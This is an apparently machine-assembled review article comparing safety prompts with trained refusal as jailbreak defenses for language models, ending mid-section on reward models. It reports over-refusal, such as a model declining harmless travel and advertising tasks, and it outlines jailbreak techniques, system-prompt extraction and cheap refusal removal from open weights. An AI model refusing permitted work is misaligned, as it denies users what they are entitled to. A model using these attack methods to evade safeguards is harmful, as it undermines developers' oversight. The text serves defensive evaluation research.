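# Jailbreak resistance of safety prompts compared with trained refusal

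## Safety instructions in the prompt and refusal trained into the weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta turn these programs into chat assistants, and they want the assistants to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, working malware or fraud. Developers can add text to what the model reads, such as a paragraph before the conversation that instructs it to decline harmful requests, or they can train the model further on examples or rewards that favor refusing. Users get around both methods with *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Anyone who deploys a model therefore has to decide how far to rely on each method. Much published evidence is relevant to that choice, but few experiments address it directly.

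### What each method changes

A model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. It picks one, appends it, and repeats. The sequence it reads is its *context*, which has a maximum length, the context window. The numbers that turn context into probabilities are its *weights*. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakZoo*, a survey of attacks and defenses, write the probability of a whole reply as a product, in which each token depends on everything before it:

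p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A safety prompt s lengthens the context but leaves the weights θ unchanged, so the model draws its reply y to a user's message u from p_θ(y | s, u). Safety training instead changes the weights to θ′, and the model draws its reply from p_θ′(y | u). Neither method adds a separate step that checks rules before the model answers. A refusal is one possible reply with some probability, and a jailbreak is a message u that makes compliance likely despite s or θ′.

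The safety prompt and the attack reach the model in one sequence of tokens. Any priority the model gives the safety prompt comes from its training, for instance on the instruction hierarchy. Under this rule, system instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank text from tools.

A *safety prompt* is text added to the input to make the model refuse harmful requests. It can be part of the *system prompt*, which a developer or operator places before the conversation to set the model's behavior. A *self-reminder* is placed around the user's message instead and reminds the model to answer responsibly. *Safety demonstrations* are example exchanges in which harmful requests are refused.

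*Trained refusal* comes from the model's weights and needs no safety instructions in the prompt. Developers usually produce it by *safety fine-tuning*. In the simplest version, they continue training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's replies, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights to make replies with high predicted ratings more likely. *Adversarial training* adds attack prompts to the training data, ideally new ones generated against the model as it trains.

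A developer can also build a prompt's effect into the weights through *prompt distillation*, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it does with it. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) did this in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* with a prompt of fourteen example conversations, to keep the prompt's influence without using a large part of the context window.

### Who can use them, and at what price

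An operator (a company that builds a product on somebody else's model) can write a safety prompt in an afternoon. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, a course project at the National University of Singapore, point out that prompt-level defenses do not depend on the language or the model, so operators can update them as attacks change. A prompt written for one model can also protect another. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports that Vicuna, an open chat model, and slightly altered copies of it became safer under jailbreak prompts when given the safety prompt written for Meta's Llama 2. Training a model to refuse requires access to the weights (or a fine-tuning service from whoever holds them), suitable data and a lot of computation.

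The two methods also require computation at different times. Ganguli and colleagues describe RLHF as computationally intensive during training and efficient afterwards. A prompt takes almost no effort to write, but the model has to process it with every request, and it takes up room in the context. That hardly matters for a one-sentence reminder in a modern context window, but it did for a prompt of fourteen conversations in 2022.

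A developer can remove a safety prompt more easily than trained refusal. Llama 2, which Meta released with open weights in 2023, at first came with a default system prompt that ruled out harmful, unethical and illegal content. After users complained that the model refused harmless requests, Meta recommended removing the prompt as the default while keeping it as an example. The change took one edit to a code repository and is recorded in an appendix to *Making Them Ask and Answer* (2024). To undo trained refusal, a developer would normally need another round of training and testing. Once weights are public, though, outsiders can remove it cheaply. The research organization FAR.AI built *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* to strip refusal from open-weight models and measure what they can then do. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues,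 2024) estimates that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model costs under $5 of computation.

An attacker may be able to read a safety prompt. *Is the System Message Really Important to Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) recommends that providers embed carefully designed, concealed system messages, but a concealed message is still in the model's context, and a user can try to get the model to repeat it. An attacker who has the text can then practice attacks on a copy of the system, and one who runs the model on their own hardware can leave the prompt out. Trained refusal has no text to leak, although anyone can probe it by sending requests, and anyone with the weights can study it for as long as they like.

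### The attacks

A defense that stops one kind of jailbreak may do little against another. *Fixed templates* are wordings, often a role or a fictional frame, that people have found and shared. In *automated search*, a program writes the attack. Some programs alter a string of characters step by step, guided by the model's own probabilities, while others have a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. These searches can take many queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the best-known method of the first kind, uses 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimize a 20-token suffix.

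*Multi-turn persuasion* spreads a request over a conversation and escalates gradually. In tests on *SoSBench* (2025), a set of harmful requests from six scientific fields, this weakened refusals even in models that had seemed comparatively safe on single messages. *Long-context examples*, also known as the many-shot jailbreak, fill a long prompt with exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. *Repeated sampling* sends the same request, or trivially altered copies, many times. It works because models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so a request that fails on the first try may succeed on the fiftieth.

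Researchers can run most of these as a *static attack*, which is fixed in advance, or as an *adaptive attack*, which they adjust using feedback from the defense. The two kinds of attack give very different results.

In *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or the output of a tool, and the user is the victim. This is a different problem from jailbreaking, though the same papers often cover both. Nasr and colleagues tested three prompting defenses and three defenses based on training against existing attacks. In each group, two were aimed at injection and one at jailbreaks. The distinction matters most for prompting defenses. One of the injection defenses repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model keeps to the user's task. This makes sense only if the user is not the attacker, so a success rate against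 injection is no evidence about jailbreaks.

### Counting successes

The standard measure of jailbreak resistance is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful behaviors, for which the attack works. The rate depends heavily on which of the two a study counts.

If a model's attack success rate (ASR) on a certain harmful request is 1% per attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In general, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)^K for K attempts with success probability p. A test that counts a behavior as broken after any success in 100 attempts would therefore give the same model an ASR of about 63% on requests like this one. A defense that cut p to 0.1% would be a tenfold improvement, but an attacker with 1,000 tries would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding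 at least once.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published comparisons that set one attack's success over many tries against another's success on a single try. One study of Llama 2 reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG, but it had picked the most harmful-looking of 392 replies to each request for its own attack and looked at only one reply for GCG. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave Llama 2 each of 160 unaltered requests from an earlier jailbreak comparison 50 times, at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison had reached 88%, also with about 50 tries but under a different judge. Both figures are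 inflated because some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the ten requests about political activity clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

The average success rate per attempt does not determine how many behaviors repeated attempts will break. If the 1% comes from one request in a hundred that always works and ninety-nine that never do, 100 tries at each still break only 1% of them. By contrast, Chouldechova and colleagues found that, over most settings in Llama 2, more randomness left the average one-try rate near 20% but gave more requests a small chance of success, and the rate over 49 tries rose.

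In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, an attack success rate of 66.67% for Llama 2 means four successes out of six, because only six prompts in the benchmark were known to work on that model.

### Who decides what counts as a success

Researchers usually mark the thousands of replies with software, using a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or another language model with a rubric. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, and found that 23 did not define harm. They also ran eight automated judges on the same replies from Llama 2 and Llama 3 under the GCG attack. A human annotator counted successes on 4.2% of requests for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark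 of harmful requests, scored Llama 2 as the weaker model (4.4% against 1.9%). OpenAI's moderation tool scored it as the stronger one (3.5% against 7.7%), largely because the tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels came from one person, and the HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, a paper that used either judge alone could have reported a ranking that the human labels did not support.

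Automated judges raise more false alarms as an attack makes more tries, so an attack that samples up to 10,000 replies per request collects the judge's mistakes along with any real successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under several attacks, and the judges did on average only slightly better than chance. People labeled only replies that a first judge had already flagged, so the labels reveal false alarms but give almost no information about harmful replies that judges miss.

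Judges sometimes miss compliant replies. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) describes a grader that marked none of 900 replies as compliant but still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of them. Relying on the agreement rate alone would have led to certifying an unsafe model.

Chouldechova and colleagues calculate the expected reported attack success rate as TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 46% and 60% because the judge errs in different directions. When α is close to zero, as it is for a defense that works, the expected reported rate is roughly FPR and consists mostly of the judge's false alarms.

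*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of evaluator affects how much robustness a study attributes to a defense. This matters when comparing safety prompts with safety training, because a model given a self-reminder may phrase its refusals differently from a model with more safety training, perhaps discussing the request at greater length before declining. If the evaluator misjudges one style of refusal, the model that uses the other style will look safer by comparison.

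### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. A developer can reach almost any ASR by accepting enough *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, reports an extreme case. Before any tuning, its model refused all 500 harmful Hausa prompts. It was also unhelpful on 74.4% of the harmless ones, since it could barely write Hausa, and the judge rated 96.2% of its refusals as low quality.

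Safety-trained models can over-refuse in strange ways. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes one, SafeLM, that declined to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was not appropriate, and declined to design a diaper advertisement on the grounds that it would not help with anything about children's products. Safety prompts also cause over-refusal, as Meta found with Llama 2. Reports of attack success rate (ASR) should therefore include the over-refusal rate for the same model and prompt, preferably measured on both ordinary harmless requests and harmless requests that look dangerous.

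### Separating the prompt from the training

The main obstacle to comparing the two methods is that nearly every published result for a "prompt-based" defense comes from a model with safety training already in its weights. Researchers take a chat model, measure its ASR, add a self-reminder and measure again. Say the rate falls from 40% to 10%. Those 30 points are the effect of a prompt on a trained model. Perhaps the reminder would have worked on any model that can follow instructions. Perhaps it only triggered a refusal that training had put there. The experiment cannot tell these apart. Four measurements could, on one base model with the same attacks, the same number of attempts and the same judge:

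| | No safety prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | How often the model complies with no defense at all | What the prompt achieves alone |
| Safety training | What trained refusal achieves alone | What the two achieve together (most "prompt-based" results) |

The diagonal from the prompted model without refusal training to the unprompted model with it compares the two methods directly. The bottom row shows how much a prompt adds when an operator's model already refuses, which is a more practical question. If a prompt does little for an untrained model and a lot for a trained one, its effect depends on the training.

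Ganguli and colleagues came close to this design in 2022 with plain, prompted and RLHF versions of the same models, but the conditions were not fully separate. The plain model had one example conversation in its context, and the RLHF model started out as a prompted model.

The closest test of a safety prompt without trained refusal is an experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who disabled trained refusal in the weights of several chat models and then sent them 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of the requests without its system prompt and 22.6% with its default safety prompt. The 70-billion-parameter version complied with 62.9% without the prompt and 4.4% with it. The system prompt did not restore refusal in Alibaba's Qwen 7B, which complied with 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it. Qwen's prompt is minimal, while Llama 2's contains explicit safety guidelines,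 but a further analysis suggested that the wording does not explain the whole gap and that the two model families may respond differently to system-level instructions in general. The requests contained no jailbreak text, and the modified Llama 2 models kept the rest of their training, including whatever taught them to follow a system prompt.

Base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no chat training, also refuse harmful requests, so they are not a fully clean test of a safety prompt's effect. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, a 2024 LessWrong post, three base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. One of the three, LLaMA 1, predates ChatGPT, so leaked chatbot transcripts cannot explain its refusals. A reader who tried an older model, Pythia 12B, reported a refusal rate of 13%, which rose to 100% with Vicuna's system prompt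 in front. That prompt describes a helpful, detailed and polite assistant and contains no safety instruction. In many of the refusals, the model claimed not to understand or not to be able to help, which is also how the Hausa model got its perfect score. This is only one reader's comment, but it shows how easily the top row of the table can mislead.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that base models generally have a higher attack success rate than their safety-trained counterparts, and that the gap shrinks considerably when the researchers force both to begin the reply with a refusal phrase. A few words in the context can thus replace much of the effect of safety training, as long as they open the reply. An operator who writes a system prompt cannot guarantee that the reply will open this way.

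Differences in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, make the top row even harder to interpret. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a standard base model had an ASR of 44% on a test of unsafe text completions, and one whose pretraining included safety measures had 11%. In *Beyond Safe Data*, the standard baseline had an ASR of 9.89% on a test of the same name, lower than the safety-pretrained model in the first paper. Commenters on the LessWrong post noted that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data and that Alibaba added synthetic and instruction data to Qwen2's. A downloaded base model may therefore already have had a fair amount of training that works as safety training. Researchers who want a top row without it will have to train their own model or use one like Pythia, whose training data are known.

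## Prompt-based defenses: how they work and how they score on known attacks

A safety prompt can be a human-written instruction, a few example refusals, or a string of tokens found by automated search. Researchers published versions of each in 2023 and early 2024 and reported large drops in attack success, mostly on chat models that already had some safety training. Developers have since replaced most of those models, so the original scores are out of date, but researchers still use the same prompts as baselines in 2026.

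### Self-reminders

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that adds text before and after the user's message. The two sentences before it tell ChatGPT to be responsible, to avoid harmful or misleading content and to answer the query responsibly. The sentence after it repeats the first instruction. The name comes from psychology, where a self-reminder is a cue that helps a person stick to a behavior. Many jailbreaks tell the model it is now in a mode without rules, and Xie and colleagues reasoned that text outside the user's message could set a mode too.

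For attacks they took 76 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat, dropped two that needed editing by hand, tried the rest on undefended ChatGPT and kept the 58 that worked more than 20% of the time. They combined each with ten malicious instructions, such as writing fake news or a deceptive email, and ran the resulting 580 prompts five times. The ASRs are shares of attempts:

| Model | No reminder | Self-reminder |
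|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.17% | 4.97% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.69% | 69.62% |

The reminder prevented between 65% and 77% of successful attacks on the first three models but only 20% on Vicuna. Xie and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's training, which put little emphasis on values, and argue that a reminder helps only a model that has already learned such values. The results fit that explanation, though Vicuna differs from the others in more than its safety training. The Llama 2 models from which Arditi and colleagues removed trained refusal still refused most requests under their default safety prompt, so a prompt can have some effect without trained refusal.

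Because of the filter, the 67.21% figure covers only prompts already known to beat ChatGPT. The jailbreaks that worked best despite the reminder either gave very detailed instructions for one specific goal or forbade the phrases that a refusal would contain. Placement also mattered, since the first half of the reminder alone worked better than the second half alone, and both together worked best.

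The reminder did worst against a multi-step attack that tried to extract email addresses and included a made-up reply in which ChatGPT seemed to accept its new role. For addresses that appear often in the source data, the reminder cut this attack's success rate only from 93.20% to 80.00%, compared with a drop from 62.60% to 21.00% for a one-message version. A reply that appears to come from the assistant may influence the model more than an instruction does.

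### Safety demonstrations

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, used that influence for defense. They sent Vicuna harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of about 500, without any jailbreak and recorded its refusals. They then placed one or two of these exchanges before the user's message, as if they were earlier turns in the conversation. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, in this case refusal. The examples added at most 2% to the running time.

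The tests covered four models and two external attacks: GCG suffixes computed on other models, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request for up to 20 rounds. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of requests for which the attack worked.

| Attack and defense | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defense | 60% | 21% | 35% | 1% |
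| GCG, two demonstrations | 4% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| PAIR, no defense | 59% | 26% | 43% | 20% |
| PAIR, two demonstrations | 48% | 2% | 12% | 2% |

On Vicuna, the two demonstrations nearly stopped the GCG suffixes but did little against PAIR's fluent rewrites. When the attacker ran GCG with the demonstrations in place, the average attack success rate on the three open models fell only from 65% to 40%.

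Wei and colleagues also have a theorem about why so few examples are enough. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful part and a safe part, P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S, where safety training makes λ small. Every refusal in the context is evidence that the safe part is speaking. If each one is at least e^Δ times as probable under the safe part as under the harmful part, then k refusals shrink the odds on the harmful part by a factor of at least e^(kΔ). To bring the expected harm within ε of the safe part's, it is enough to have

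k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

For an attacker who fills the context with harmful examples, the middle term is ln(1/λ) instead. For example, with λ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and Δ = 2, the defender needs two examples and the attacker five. This difference comes entirely from λ, which training determines, and at λ = 0.5 both would need the same number.

The theorem makes two strong assumptions: that earlier conversation has no effect on how either part answers, and that both parts assign the same probability to anything the user writes. Under the second assumption, a role-play template in the user's message cannot change the balance between the parts, although such templates do work on real models. The theorem therefore covers plain harmful requests and attacks made of example dialogues, but not GCG and PAIR, the attacks in the table.

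### Prompts found by search

People wrote the reminders and picked the demonstrations by hand. In 2024 two groups used automated search instead, with an idea from adversarial training: look for the defense that holds up against an attacker who is also searching. Here the search changes only a few tokens of the prompt. The usual objective is a minimax problem. For a harmful request x, a set A(x) of possible jailbroken versions, a safety prompt s and a refusal y_safe, it reads

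min over s of max over x̃ ∈ A(x) of [ −log p(y_safe | x̃, s) ]

The attacker picks the version x̃ that makes the refusal least likely, and the defender picks the text s that makes this worst case as mild as possible. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, call their objective minimax too, but write it as two nested minimizations. With the defensive text s made explicit, it becomes

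min over s of [ −log p(y_safe | x̃*, s) ], where x̃* = the x̃ ∈ A(x) that minimizes [ −log p(y_harm | x̃, s) ]

Their attacker maximizes the probability of a harmful reply y_harm. This is equivalent to the first problem, minimizing the probability of a refusal, only if the same version does both. That will often be roughly true, but it isn't guaranteed.

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) searches for a 20-token suffix that goes after the user's message. It uses the same search method as the GCG attack, but to make refusal more likely instead of a harmful reply. Zhou and colleagues ran it for 500 steps on Llama 2 7B with 25 harmful instructions. Every 50 steps, the program generates new GCG and PAIR attacks against the current suffix, adds a set of handwritten jailbreaks, and keeps whichever attack makes the harmful reply most likely. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to estimate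 which replacement tokens at each position in the suffix would most raise the probability of refusal. It shortlists 256 tokens per position, tries a random batch of 64 swaps, and keeps the best.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, search for a 15-token prefix d in a similar way, and alternate between improving an attack string a and improving the prefix. Their defender also has to keep the model useful on an ordinary question q with a good answer y_good:

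min over d of [ −α · log p(y_good | d, q) − (1 − α) · log p(y_safe | d, x, a) ]

In Mo and colleagues' tests, a smaller weight α gave more resistance but a less useful model. The resulting prefix is garbled text, which they suspect helps it work across languages and encodings. Against requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, the prefix cut GPT-3.5's ASR from 32% to 2%, while a self-reminder cut it to 13%.

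Mo and colleagues' prefix cut the average attack success rate over five automated attacks from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama 2. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviors, the RPO suffix cut the success rate of GCG to 0% on all six models and that of PAIR from 50% to 6% on GPT-4, although the search for the suffix used only Llama 2. It was less effective against the handwritten jailbreaks on Vicuna (79% to 70%), which Zhou and colleagues attributed to that model's lack of safety training.

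Zhou and colleagues then tested the same suffix on HarmBench, which has more behaviors and more kinds of attack. On GPT-4, it lowered PAIR's success rate only from 33.8% to 31.2%. Although the suffix had been optimized against PAIR, it prevented just 8% of PAIR's successes on HarmBench, compared with 88% on JailbreakBench. Zhou and colleagues point to HarmBench behaviors that were not used in optimizing the suffix, such as copyright infringement. Averaged over six attacks, the ASR fell from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4 and from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna. These reductions are useful but much smaller than those on JailbreakBench. Nasr and colleagues later broke RPO with adaptive attacks.

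A theorem in the RPO paper seems to limit how badly the suffix can do against an attacker it was not built for. According to the text, protection may shrink when the new attacker is stronger, but the printed bound adds the term for stronger attackers, so the guarantee improves as attackers get stronger. Because of this contradiction, the theorem as printed offers no assurance.

### One defense, several scores

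The papers overlap enough to compare. All three ran PAIR against Llama 2 7B and report these success rates:

| Source | No defense | Self-reminder | Safety demonstrations | Searched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | 60% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Wei and colleagues | 26% | 25% | 2% | not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4% | not tested | 6% | 0% |

The undefended rate ranges from 4% to 60% across papers that name the same model and attack, so the attack or the judging must differ a good deal between them. The self-reminder is a nearly complete defense in the first row and doesn't help in the second, even though the two papers share three authors and both used AdvBench. On Vicuna, Mo and colleagues report the same rate with the self-reminder as without it, to the percentage point, for each of five attacks. A changed prompt is unlikely to leave all five figures the same, so the row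 may be a mistake.

The results probably disagree partly because the papers used different reminders. Wei and colleagues put theirs only in the system message, while Xie and colleagues had found that wrapping the user's message worked better than a prefix. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses one of several reworded reminders, chosen at random and placed before the input. A low baseline score for "self-reminder" in a later paper may therefore be weak evidence about the original prompt.

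### Role-style and task-style prompts

Operators usually write a system prompt and often add examples to it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested how the two interact. Their role-style prompt tells the model that it is a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, while their task-style prompt tells it that its task is to give helpful, accurate and safe responses. Both also tell the model to refuse harmful requests. They added three demonstrations to each prompt, either harmless exchanges (such as a question about the capital of France) or refusals.

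The requests came from four benchmarks: AdvBench with 520, HarmBench with 300, SG-Bench with 1,442 and XSTest with 450. Wang and colleagues put each request into six fixed jailbreaks. Two are role-play templates, one assigns an evil persona, one turns the request into a poem, one forces an affirmative opening and one forbids the usual words of refusal. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, judged the replies. The safety rates on AdvBench, which are 100% minus the ASR per attempt, were:

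| Model | No prompt | Role | Role + harmless examples | Role + refusals | Task | Task + harmless examples | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
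| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Without demonstrations, both prompts helped every model, by 6 to 39 points. Wang and colleagues report as their main finding that harmless demonstrations raised the safety rate of role-style prompts by 2.0 points on average and lowered that of task-style prompts by 6.6 on average and 21.2 at most. They give the largest gain with a role-style prompt as both 4.3 points (harmless demonstrations on Pangu) and 4.5 points (refusal demonstrations on Qwen 7B).

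The averages need correcting. The 6.6-point loss includes the reasoning model, while the 2.0-point gain is meant to exclude it. But in the table, the gain is 1.4 points for the other four models and 0.1 for all five. Wang and colleagues' averages over all four benchmarks are all negative. For role-style prompts, they are −0.6 points with harmless examples and −0.9 with refusals. For task-style prompts, they are −3.0 and −4.0. Each average is smaller in magnitude than its standard deviation, which ranges from 3.1 to 7.6 points. Without the reasoning model, harmless examples raise the role-style rate by 0.8 points across the benchmarks, and Pangu accounts for about three quarters of that.

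On ordinary chat models, demonstrations make little difference to a role-style prompt but can weaken a task-style one considerably. On Qwen 7B, adding three harmless exchanges to the task-style prompt lowered the safety rate to 75.3%, below the 79.0% measured with no safety prompt. On Qwen3 8B, however, the same examples raised the task-style prompt's score by 4.7 points, and by 8.4 on HarmBench.

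### Two explanations

Wang and colleagues explain the gain by Bayesian updating and the loss by attention. The Bayesian part treats the model as if it were inferring a hidden concept θ, such as "safe assistant", from the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) in its context:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

This follows from Bayes' rule if the model makes such an inference, which is the assumption that matters. After a few refusals, the formula favors the safe concept because refusals are more probable under it. But an unsafe assistant is about as likely as a safe one to name the capital of France correctly, so harmless examples should barely change the estimate. On AdvBench, the four non-reasoning models did gain less from harmless examples than from refusals, 1.4 points against 2.2. The formula also has no term for the style of the system prompt, so refusals should help a task-style prompt too, but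 they lowered its safety rate on four of the five models.

The attention argument starts from the weights a model gives to earlier tokens when it produces the next one. These weights add up to one, so extra tokens necessarily leave less for the instruction if the underlying scores stay the same. Wang and colleagues further claim that the instruction's share falls in proportion to L₀/(L₀ + L_F), where L₀ is the length of the instruction and L_F that of the examples. This requires tokens to have roughly equal scores. They also assume that a model is less likely to follow an instruction that gets less attention. Neither step explains why a role-style prompt should avoid this effect, since it is about as long as a task-style prompt and sits in the same place. They attribute the difference to the extra attention that models give to the first tokens of a context, but in their setup the task-style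 prompt comes first too.

Wang and colleagues also infer from the formula that refusals do more damage than harmless examples because refusals are longer. But refusals did more damage on three models and less on two, and the refusal is the shorter of the two sample exchanges printed in the paper. They did not measure attention, and because they tried only one number of examples, they could not test their prediction that the effects grow as examples are added. They describe the mechanisms as hypotheses, which is fair, and the measurements in the table do not depend on those hypotheses.

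### Reasoning modes

In Wang and colleagues' tests, models were easier to jailbreak when they wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering. With no safety prompt, Qwen3 8B responded safely to 75.6% of AdvBench requests that used a jailbreak in its normal mode and 52.0% in its reasoning mode. For Pangu, the rates were 84.3% and 42.1%. Pangu was also less safe in reasoning mode without a jailbreak, at 75.0% compared with 99.8% in normal mode.

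The role-style prompt helped the reasoning version of Qwen3 more than any other model, raising its safety rate by 38.8 points. Adding demonstrations then lowered the rate by 5.0 points with harmless examples and 13.2 with refusals. With the task-style prompt, the losses were 4.9 and 15.9 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that each reasoning step gives the attack another chance to make the model comply. They don't test this, and their safety-prompt experiments include only one reasoning model. The result is a reason to test a reasoning model's system prompt separately, but it is weak evidence about larger systems because both models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

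### What a fixed set of attacks can show

Apart from the adaptive runs, every score so far comes from attacks that existed before the defense or that the defender chose. Such tests are good at catching bad defenses, since a prompt that fails against templates anyone can copy from a website is not worth deploying. If the model and judge stay the same, the tests can also show which of two wordings works better against people who paste those templates.

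A score on known attacks is not an upper bound on what an attacker will achieve. An average score even understates what someone with the same list of attacks can do. Over the six jailbreaks, the average attack success rate against undefended Pangu on AdvBench requests was 15.7%, but the poem template succeeded on 1.5% and the forced affirmative opening on 36.9%. An attacker who tries the templates in turn will soon settle on the forced opening, and can then start rewriting it. Whoever assembles the set can also change the average by adding or dropping weak templates.

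### The cost in refusals

The early papers mostly used standard ability tests to check whether their prompts made the models worse. With a self-reminder, ChatGPT's scores on twelve language tasks hardly changed, apart from a loss of about four points on one task. Xie and colleagues also noticed that its replies contained more sentences about being a responsible AI. Zhou and colleagues found no unnecessary refusals with RPO, but Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 6.57 to 5.96.

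The MT-Bench results also conflict. Wei and colleagues found that two safety demonstrations raised GPT-4's score from 8.89 to 9.24. Mo and colleagues found that the same method lowered the score from 9.32 to 6.67, and that a self-reminder lowered it to 6.28.

Questions about grammar or translation are unlikely to trigger refusals, so these tests are likely to miss most over-refusal. XSTest is better suited to finding it because it includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, along with 200 that are unsafe. Wang and colleagues used XSTest, but they report a single refusal rate under jailbreak for all 450 prompts, with no breakdown by safety prompt. Their 78.0% for Pangu implies that the model refused at least 60% of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every unsafe one. The figure doesn't show how many of those refusals a safety prompt would add.

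In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a system prompt asking for psychologically informed refusals raised the refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts from 59.0% to 78.5%, and on its harmless prompts from 13.2% to 24.0%.

With the prompt, the model refused 39 more of the 200 unsafe prompts and 27 more of the 250 harmless ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on who uses the product. If an operator receives a hundred harmless but alarming-sounding requests for every harmful one, and the rates carry over, the model will refuse about 55 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it refuses.

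## Trained refusal: how it is built and how it scores on known attacks

Safety training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the objective. This number is computed from the model's output on training examples, and it falls as the model gets closer to the behavior its developer wants. Training methods differ in what the objective measures and in the inputs they compute it on. Which jailbreaks a trained model resists depends in large part on those inputs.

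### Learning from examples and preferences

The simplest method is fine-tuning on refusals. It needs harmful requests x paired with refusals y_safe, and ordinary questions q paired with good answers y_good. It minimizes the average of

−log p_θ(y_safe | x) − log p_θ(y_good | q)

The first term makes refusals more likely and the second keeps the model useful. A developer who gives the second term too little weight, or leaves out harmless questions that sound dangerous, should expect more over-refusal.

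The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the first term is a sum with one entry per token, and the opening tokens account for much of it. A model without refusal training may give the first words of a refusal a low probability, but once those words are there, the rest is already likely. This fits the finding in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that base models come much closer to chat models in safety when a refusal phrase opens the reply. Fine-tuning on refusals can therefore reach a low loss while changing little beyond how replies begin.

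In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model that predicts people's ratings is called the reward model, r. The developer fits it to pairs of replies that people have compared by minimizing

−log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

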